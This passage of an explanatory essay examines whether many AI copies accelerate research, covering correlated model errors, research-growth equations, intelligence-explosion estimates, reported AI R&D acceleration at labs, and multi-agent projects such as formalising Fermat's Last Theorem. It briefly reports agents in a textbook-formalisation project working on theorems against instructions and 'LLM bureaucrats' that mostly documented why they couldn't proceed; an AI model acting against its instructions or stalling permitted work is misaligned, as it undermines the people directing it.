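For independent copies it would be σ²/*n*. By comparing the two, we can work out how many independent copies would do as well as the correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of independent copies can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between copies, however large *n* gets. A correlation of 0.001 would have almost no effect on a team of ten, but it makes a million copies equivalent to only 999 independent ones.

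Measured correlations are far higher than that. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million estimates of quantities that nobody can look up exactly, using 15 open models in teams of up to 30 copies. Two copies of the same model had errors with a correlation of about 0.9, so thirty copies counted as about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error by 1.7%, whereas answers scattered evenly around the truth would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

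The copies' answers to any given question scattered independently, but around the wrong value, as if thirty people had weighed a parcel on the same faulty scale. Fortuna and Bertalanič then let the copies debate for three rounds, which shrank the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error unchanged. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy did 6.6% better than the same models in separate teams, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. The models were all fairly small and had their reasoning modes switched off, so stronger ones might do better.

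But errors do seem to remain correlated in stronger models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges that decide which of two answers is better. The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone. Combining frontier models from different companies didn't help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Google models.

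*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives a formula for how often a majority vote would be wrong with infinitely many voters. If each voter is wrong 10% of the time and the underlying correlation between voters is 0.5, the majority is still wrong 3.5% of the time. Voting increases the error rate when each voter is wrong more often than right. For example, if each voter is wrong 60% of the time and the correlation is the same, the majority is wrong 64% of the time.

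*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on a Colombian law exam. At least one model chose the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Someone could have used the group to score 98.4% if they had a perfect way of checking answers, but otherwise they would have done better to ask only the best model than to take a majority vote.

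Voting has worked well in other cases. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which taking the most common of several answers raised a model's score on school mathematics by 17.9 percentage points without further training. The failed attempts went wrong at different steps and so reached different wrong answers, while the successful attempts agreed. The gain tends to shrink as models get better at answering on the first try.

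Correlated errors also matter less when copies work on different tasks, because nobody averages their answers. But if a million copies shared a misconception about metal fatigue, for example, they would repeat it in all their designs.

### Thinking for longer

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so it has to write more to do more work on a problem. This is why companies train models to reason at length before answering. Unlike separate attempts, a long chain of reasoning is serial, so the model can use an earlier result, or detect a mistake and start again.

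This made models much better at mathematics and programming, but with diminishing returns from the start. In OpenAI's 2024 results for its first such models, multiplying the computing by a given factor raised accuracy by roughly the same amount each time. More tokens don't necessarily make up for a weaker model, as DeepSeek's result in the physics test showed.

How much longer reasoning helps depends heavily on the kind of problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent comparison, using a Google DeepMind benchmark of questions that are easy for people. In one, the model must look at several coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions form 136 families of four closely related ones. Each family started from a question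 that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the benchmark is designed to target weak spots.

The benchmark distinguishes between being right at least once in several tries and being right every time. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will almost certainly be right at least once in four tries, but it will be right all four times only 89% of the time. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they could solve every family of questions given several tries. They averaged 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right on every question in a family and across repeated tries.

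So these models nearly always had the ability to answer correctly, but didn't use it reliably. Retrying can fix this with little extra compute if something catches the wrong answers. An agent that works alone usually acts on its first answer, and may have no reason to suspect when that answer is wrong.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with questions about text and symbols. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of their wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%.

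Other tests from the same autumn point to the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks that people solve at a glance. Of these, 53% were mistakes about what was visible in the picture, 41% were wrong guesses about things the picture only implies, such as a movement or somebody's intention, and 5% were errors of abstract reasoning. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short-answer questions covering seven kinds of visual task that people find easy.

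A likely reason is that a model usually turns a picture into numbers before it starts to reason. If those numbers leave out which mugs are steaming, the model can't recover that by reasoning for longer. A program that enlarges part of the original picture might help, because it gives the model new information. Engineers work from drawings, scans and photographs of cracked parts, so this weakness would affect much of their work.

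### What people achieved with time and numbers

Human science is strong evidence that speed and numbers make minds more able. People 50,000 years ago probably had much the same brains as we do, and they made stone tools. Jet engines came from many more people thinking for much longer, without anyone having to become cleverer than a human.

Vinge thought speed mattered enormously, despite his doubts about speeding up a dog's mind. He wrote that most animals can adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected that machines that could run such simulations much faster would take us as far from the human past as we are from other animals.

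People got so far with ordinary brains partly because they keep what works. Suppose an invention takes ten steps, and a mind has a one in ten chance of getting each step right. If it must get all ten right in one go, its chance is 0.1¹⁰, so it will need ten billion tries on average. If it can recognise each correct step and build on it, it will need about ten tries per step, or a hundred in total. Writing, experiments and criticism let people do this across generations. A dog has none of these, so even with a thousand years to think, it would make little progress after the first year.

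AI agents can work in the same way when each step has a check. Cheap retries then make a model that succeeds only occasionally more useful, and they can cost less than using a better model. In 2024, Brown and colleagues compared prices on the software faults in SWE-bench Lite, using the tests that came with the software to identify successful fixes. Five tries at each with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one try with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

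Someone designing a heat pump gets such checks less often. If the third of ten design decisions was a mistake, the designer may find out only when the prototype fails, and by then the seven later decisions depend on it.

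## How much faster research goes with more researchers

A firm gets more out of a million copies if it gives them different work. A heat pump has a compressor, a fan, two heat exchangers and a controller, so five teams can improve the five parts at the same time, and fifty teams could probably each find a smaller piece to work on. But the firm will run out of separate pieces well before it has a million workers, and most workers added after that will repeat what others are doing or wait for them to finish.

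*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) contrasts research with manufacturing. A company that doubles its factories, staff and materials can make at least twice as many heat pumps, because the second factory can do exactly what the first one does. But a second research team that does exactly what the first one does produces another copy of the same blueprint, which is worth almost nothing.

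Researchers also have to wait for results, since they can't learn from a prototype until it has run. And they tend to find the easy improvements first, which leaves the hard ones for later researchers.

### The research equation

Economists usually describe all this with one equation:

g = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

- *A* is the level of technology, for example how many AI workers one chip can run.
- *g* is the yearly growth rate of *A*.
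- *L* is the number of researchers.
- *c* is a constant that fits the equation to the pace people have observed.
- λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among many people. At 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast. Duplication and waiting push it below 1.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0, they never do.

Solomonoff's equation for the falling cost of computing is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, which is why his forecast reached infinity so quickly.

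Multiplying the number of researchers by some factor multiplies the speed of progress by that factor to the power λ. With a thousand times as many researchers, research goes about 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and about 178 times as fast if λ is 0.75.

| λ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 times faster | 5.6 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
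| 0.75 | 5.6 | 178 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

β doesn't change these figures, but it changes what they are worth. At a λ of 0.5, the larger staff gets through about 32 years of the old staff's work every year, and the later years of that work yield less than the earlier ones. Suppose technology grows by 5% a year at first. If ideas stayed equally easy to find, 32 years of work would improve it nearly fivefold. If β is 1, the same work improves it only 2.6-fold.

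To keep technology growing at a steady rate, then, a society has to keep adding researchers. The equation also gives the number it needs. Growth is steady when λ times the growth rate of *L* equals β times the growth rate of *A*, so

λ/β = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of research effort.

Economists can measure both growth rates, at least roughly.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

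The philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first fish are near the surface and easily fooled, but later each catch takes hours or days. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) gives examples from several industries. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew 15% more slowly, so each dollar of research produced little more than half as much growth as before.

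In the best-known measurement, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that the chip industry's research productivity, meaning progress per unit of research effort, fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years only because the industry put in eighteen times as much effort.

In those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. In the equation, that gives a λ/β of about 5, so each doubling of effort went with roughly five doublings of capacity. More research still led to very large gains, even though ideas for better chips got harder to find.

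Falling research productivity may have other causes. *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an essay on the EA Forum, cites a suggestion by Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that red tape and changes in culture have made researchers less productive. If he is right, the problems may be no harder than before, but red tape would still slow down a million artificial researchers. In the main rival theory, a growing economy spreads its researchers over more and more products, so each product gets a smaller share of the effort. A firm could avoid this by setting all its copies to work on one product. But chips are evidence against the theory, since research productivity fell within a single line of products.

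Measurements like these give only the ratio of λ to β. A low λ with a low β can produce the same history as a high λ with a high β, because the number of researchers has grown slowly and steadily. If that number suddenly rose a thousandfold, research would speed up by very different amounts in the two cases.

### Trammell's objection

In the equation, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast unless λ is zero. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is wrong and gives the example of a robot factory whose managers want to produce robots more quickly or cheaply. They couldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers they hired, because someone has to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

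If the current staff would take ten years to double productivity and λ is 0.5, the equation implies that about 280 billion times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes.

Trammell therefore adds another quantity, which he calls parallelization technology: whatever lets people or machines divide up research, carry out the parts at the same time and put the results together. The scarcer of two things then sets the limit:

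effective research = the smaller of (raw research effort, the effort that parallelization technology can use).

An accurate simulator of the production line would count as this kind of technology, because engineers could test many changes at once instead of stopping the real line to test each one. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents would also count.

Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers gains a million artificial ones, but its tools allow only 20,000 to do useful work at a time. With a λ of 0.5, the old equation gives a 32-fold speed-up. Under Trammell's rule, effective research is 20 times what it was, and the speed-up is about 4.5-fold. The other 980,000 researchers add nothing until the tools improve.

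Trammell believes that in the past the tools usually improved fast enough, and a lack of researchers was the tighter limit. That would explain why economists could leave this quantity out. Human research staffs took decades to grow as much as an artificial one could in a few years.

Even with far more chips, researchers could not avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result, because there are too many possibilities. Trammell illustrates this for AI research. Even if each weight could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. With today's storage, keeping them all would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose their experiments, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. Each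 experiment also has steps that must happen in order. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but finishing any one of them sooner takes better technology, such as faster chips.

Trammell focuses mainly on the case where AI takes over AI research, so that better AI adds researchers, who then improve AI further. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as this workforce grows, parallelization never limits progress, and the old equation holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, progress can still accelerate without limit, but this takes longer. If it only keeps up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

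Trammell accepts that copies are far easier to organise than people. A new engineer needs months to learn how a project works, but a new copy can start with an existing copy's project history and read all the others' code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in the number of researchers a project can use. There would still be a limit, though, and a workforce that keeps multiplying will reach it.

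He also mentions advantages that don't depend on the number of researchers. AI systems may improve much faster than people at judging which research ideas are promising. They presumably won't leave to found a rival company. Designers might eventually make them more varied than a human team, though at present copies are much too alike.

How much extra researchers speed up research also depends on the kind of progress. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), attributes most gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. A hundred teams can look for a hundred small changes at the same time if the changes have little to do with each other, but extra teams hardly help if each change becomes possible only after the one before.

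Nobody has measured where the limit lies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, and finding the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work. One candidate problem is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps since May 2024.

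METR has already used the speedrun for a related test, which varied spending rather than the number of agents. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each. At the human rate, $10,000 would have produced a gain of about 4%. GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and two older models nothing. The agents did relatively well on small budgets but fell behind as the budgets grew. More recent models may do better, but these results show the pattern expected when a shortage of good ideas limits what extra effort can achieve.

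### When the workers improve the workers

Vinge used the example of a dog to argue that speeding up a mind doesn't make it cleverer. The best answer is that AI researchers, unlike a dog, could redesign their own minds, and a large workforce of them could spend its time making better AI. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one company could run the equivalent of at least millions once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. That is roughly the thousandfold increase in the table above.

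To see whether such a process speeds up or slows down, let AI do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The equation becomes

g = c × A^(λ−β), with a new constant *c*.

If λ is larger than β, growth gets faster as technology improves. If it is smaller, growth slows down. Everything therefore depends on whether the ratio

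r = λ/β

is above or below 1. Economists call *r* the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times technology doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Naam's self-designing machine, which got half a doubling out of each doubling of its ability, would have an *r* of 0.5.

The table assumes that λ is 0.5 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| r | 1st doubling | 10th doubling | 20th doubling |
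|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 months | 13 months | 31 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.25 | 6 months | 3.2 months | 1.6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.3 months | 1 week |

When *r* is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. As with Solomonoff's infinity, this mostly shows that the equation must fail somewhere. But twenty doublings are already a millionfold improvement, so it matters how many happen before the equation fails.

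Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates *r* by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Image recognition programs doubled in efficiency about every 15 months. Programs for translation and the game of Go did so every four to six months, though those estimates cover shorter periods and use rougher data. The computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14, and the cost of running one halved about every 3.6 months. Eth and Davidson settled on efficiency doubling every six months for language models. Research effort, as far as they could measure it, had doubled more slowly, so they concluded that *r* was probably above 1. If so, the first systems able to do all AI research might produce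 far better ones within months, without new chips.

Their comparison measures research effort only by the number of human researchers, but those researchers also had far more computing for experiments every year. If much of the improvement in software came from the extra computing, the software improved less per unit of effort than it seems, and *r* is lower.

Most later estimates of *r* are a little above 1. Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

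That would require algorithms to have a lot of room for improvement. With a λ of 0.5 and an *r* of 1.9, algorithms must become about 17,000 times more efficient before growth is ten times faster. This is conceivable, since the production-planning algorithms that Kurzweil cited improved 43,000-fold in fifteen years. With an *r* of 1.2, however, the same speedup takes a trillionfold improvement. An *r* slightly above 1 may therefore make little practical difference if efficiency reaches a limit first.

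Thorstad thinks the idea assumes implausible growth. He cites one of Bostrom's models, in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He also cites a 1960 model of world population that fitted the past well and predicted infinitely many people by 2026. Growth that accelerates for a while usually flattens out, and he would want very strong evidence before believing that machine intelligence will be an exception. He adds that artificial researchers can't escape diminishing returns, because the remaining discoveries are hard to find whoever is looking for them.

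Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but β already accounts for this. An *r* above 1 only requires the workforce to grow fast enough to make up for it, as it did in the chip industry. Thorstad's argument is stronger over many cycles, because the estimates of *r* come from a few decades of data at most, and β may change when algorithms are thousands of times better. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape at some point, but say that nobody knows where.

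So far, a better algorithm has only meant more workers. But Vinge doubted that quantity could produce quality, and the standard equation assumes it can. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing produces on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do.

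Each has its own *r*, and progress accelerates only if both are above 1. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, but total research rises at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing. If AI can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. Making AI more capable without adding chips doesn't help much, because the same chips then have to cover more tasks.

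Tadepalli measured capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled every four to seven months. This gave a return of 3.45 for capability, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. The ranges are very wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew values at random to reflect this uncertainty, progress took off in 49% of the draws. It took off in none of the fifth of draws where efficiency grew slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where efficiency grew fastest.

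This is the reverse of the objection about dogs. AI has been getting smarter fast enough that it could sustain the process, but it is uncertain whether the same chips will run enough of the smarter workers.

### Whether experiments hold the workers back

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. If a laboratory gets a thousand times more researchers but no more chips for experiments, the researchers may just spend a long time waiting to run their tests. This is a version of Trammell's problem in which test equipment is scarce, rather than separate tasks.

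How much a shortage of computing power slows research depends on whether thought can replace experiments. Better researchers might pick the one experiment worth running, or learn from a small model what others would learn from a large one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing and researchers can easily replace each other, firms should have bought much more computing per employee.

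Whitfill and Wu estimated that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, computing per employee rose by about 2.6%. Economists call this number the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, labor and computing can replace each other well enough that a shortage of one doesn't stop progress, and an intelligence explosion remains possible.

But the best models also grew enormously in those years. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, progress depends on how many such experiments they can run, and each has become more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically no different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments. An explosion would then require ideas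 to get easier to find as technology advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

The data, only 27 observations with one for each firm and year, can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for how much computing most firms used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which is close to what they were trying to find out.

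Chan and colleagues think the speedup from adding researchers depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and might learn to do it better. They also note that a training run can take three months or more. A workforce that invents a better training method in an afternoon still has to wait for the new model, unless it can keep improving the old one in the meantime.

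### What the companies have seen

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it had found no significant speed-up in AI research. Some speed-up should be visible by now, because AI companies have large numbers of artificial workers and every reason to use them on this research. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news report, AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's contribution, and people remained essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. DeepMind's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase was not statistically significant. The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the trend, which DeepMind attributed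 to more investment and computing.

About six weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited its recent progress to AI that helps improve AI, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He may know of newer results, but Mint reports no measurements from him, so the October figures remain the better evidence.

At Anthropic, the effect looks larger. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main result was that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It tentatively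 attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026) and thought the true speed-up might be anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. DeepMind's 30% is at the bottom of METR's range, so the two laboratories' results may be closer than they sound.

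Anthropic's figures also allow a crude guess at λ. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said a few months earlier. If twelve times the effort doubled the pace of progress, λ would be about 0.28, and if six times the effort did, it would be 0.39. With those values, a thousand times more researchers would speed up research only 7 to 14 times. But METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, and people may well overestimate how much AI helps them. If the true gain was threefold, λ would be 0.63. The guess also leaves out computing power for experiments, which better AI assistants surely didn't increase twelvefold.

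Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts it at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. In 2026 the loss began to fall much more steeply.

The change stands out partly because the loss had hardly fallen for years before that. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. In between, OpenAI progressed mainly by training models to reason. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. The loss therefore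 shows that pretraining has sped up a great deal, but it reveals very little about how much artificial researchers contributed.

We can't tell from these results whether *r* is above 1. Adding researchers speeds up progress at first whatever *r* is, but if *r* is below 1, the gain fades. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if Anthropic's acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Finding out whether it compounds would require tracking the pace for longer and separating AI's contribution from that of new chips. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, expects much less. He reports that the length of real tasks at OpenAI that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark trend would predict.

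## What large teams of AI agents have done

In 2026 several groups each put a team of agents to work on one large job and described how it went. We can't work out where Trammell's limit lies from their accounts, because nobody repeated the same job with larger and larger teams. But a single job is a harder test of using many agents than a million unrelated tasks would be, because each agent's work has to fit with all the others'.

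### A compiler and a textbook

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described one of the smaller teams in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. It took them two weeks and about $20,000, and the resulting 100,000 lines of code could compile Linux. Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents and worked on the tests. Each agent claimed a task by leaving a note in a shared folder, so the others would pick a different one.

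The agents worked well in parallel while the compiler was failing hundreds of small tests, because each agent could take a different one. Compiling Linux, however, was a single huge task. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they got no further than one agent would have. To solve this, Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files and gave the new compiler only a random few. If the result didn't work, the fault had to be in those few, and different agents could look for bugs in different files. The finished compiler still needed GCC for a small part of Linux, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiles with all optimisation switched off.

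A team at Meta used far more agents. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 translate a 500-page graduate textbook on combinatorics into Lean, the proof checker. This process, called formalising, is laborious because proofs written for people skip obvious steps, all of which must be written out for Lean. Some agents wrote out the statements, others proved them, and others reviewed each change before it entered the shared code. In a week, and for about $100,000, or $200 a page, the agents formalised all 340 of the theorems and definitions that the researchers had picked as targets.

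The project used 30,000 agents, each of which was a short run. About 13,600 of these runs were reviews. Of the other 16,400, only 3,490, or roughly one in five, produced work that entered the final code. More than half of the tokens went to runs that were lost when the researchers restarted the system, often to fix technical faults.

Some of the waste came from having so many agents. Every change had to pass through a single queue. While one change waited, others went in ahead of it, and often it no longer fitted when its turn came. The agent that wrote it then had to redo it. Some agents gave up and reported the problem instead. The system launched more agents to deal with these reports, and their changes joined the same queue.

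The agents also lacked a common view of the project. They defined one basic notion three times, in three different chapters. They gave a more complicated notion two conflicting definitions, both wrong, and other agents proved whatever happened to be true of them. When a lemma (an intermediate theorem) was false, agents left a counterexample and a comment but didn't look for the underlying error. Some agents tried, against instructions, to prove difficult theorems that the book only cites. Strict rules about documenting obstacles produced what Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats", agents that mostly recorded why they couldn't proceed. A few times, the researchers stopped all work and had new agents write a report on what remained to be done.

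Gloeckle and colleagues thought a graph showing which tasks depend on which others would have made the run more efficient. Anthropic's agents had such a graph when they formalised Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Why the first attempts at Fermat failed

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It is 129 pages long and relies on much earlier mathematics, most of which nobody had put into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians expected the formalisation to take years. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents completed it in eleven days, as Anthropic announced the following month. They proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of code and wrote about six billion tokens, roughly what a person thinks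 in 25,000 working days.

People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, occasionally told the agents what to prioritize.

Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the platform that later solved the problem. This is easy to understand, because the proof was too large for any agent to keep more than a small part of it in view. At ten tokens a line, its 13 million lines come to 130 million tokens, about 500 times the 262,000 tokens of history that Epoch AI assumes for a typical agent. An agent that needed a lemma had to search for it, and if the search missed it, the agent would prove it again, perhaps in a form that didn't fit the rest.

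Working in shared files makes matters worse. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain that when an agent changes a lemma, Lean has to recheck all the files that depend on it, and that agents who edit the same files interfere with one another. Their platform, also called Prove2Me, separates each theorem's statement from its proof:

1. An agent posts the exact statement of a theorem. After that, nobody can change it.
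2. An agent proves the theorem, either outright or by assuming other statements, say A, B and C, which may not have proofs yet.
3. Lean checks that the theorem really follows from A, B and C. Any of these without a proof is now an open task.
4. Any agent can take on A without reading B, C or the theorem itself, and can split A further in the same way.
5. Once A, B and C all have proofs, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

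The statements and the links between them form a graph that records the state of the project, so an agent with no memory of earlier work can look up which statements are still open and start on one. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, which lets agents search for an existing result before they post a new one. The person who sets up a project can fix the official wording of the most important steps in advance. Otherwise, several agents may formalise the same lemma in incompatible ways, and nobody can build on all of their work. Because statements never change, a new proof in one branch can't break another branch.

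In the Fermat run, an agent proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on the eleventh day. The rest of the graph closed within seconds, up to the theorem at the top.

In the run described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, since the team could have lost days on a false one. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma based on an argument. Another agent calculated a specific case, found that the lemma failed, and stopped it before anyone had started a proof. The agents were poor at estimating how long their work would take. They expected one step to take weeks, but it took just over two hours, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

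The successful run kept some of the earlier work, about 7% of the final proof's non-boilerplate lines, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* therefore slightly overstates the case when it concludes that the platform was the only difference between failure and success. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second success, in which a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof using general tools and a shared database. This suggests that a shared record matters more than this particular platform.

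Keeping the pieces apart had drawbacks, however. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. A fifth of the lines are copies, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Compiling everything takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, and a move to a newer version of Lean changed a quarter of the proof files. The agents spent much less time waiting but repeated a lot of work. That trade-off suits a proof, which only has to be right once, better than a product that engineers have to repair and modify for twenty years.

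### What the proof shows, and what it cost

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise a more modern proof of the same theorem. He compiled Anthropic's code, ran the standard checking tool on it and congratulated the company. But in his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026), he wrote that we learn essentially nothing about mathematics from the result. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was correct, and the agents had faithfully followed the early literature without adding to it.

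Buzzard thought the news was how much formalising AI can now do. He expects that agents that can get through thousands of pages in eleven days will soon check new research as it appears and expose gaps in published arguments. He also pointed out that his own project isn't finished. He had promised to add general definitions to Mathlib, Lean's main library, and to write a guide that lets people explore the modern proof, which he doubts Anthropic will do.

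So the agents did an enormous amount of skilled work, but mathematicians had already done the inventing.

Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million grant. The Next Web calculated that six billion output tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.1, a roughly comparable model. That figure excludes the cost of the text the agents read. In the textbook project, output accounted for only $14,000 of the $100,000 cost. If output made up the same share for Fermat, the total would have been about $2.1 million at list prices, more than the grant. Anthropic's own costs are presumably lower.

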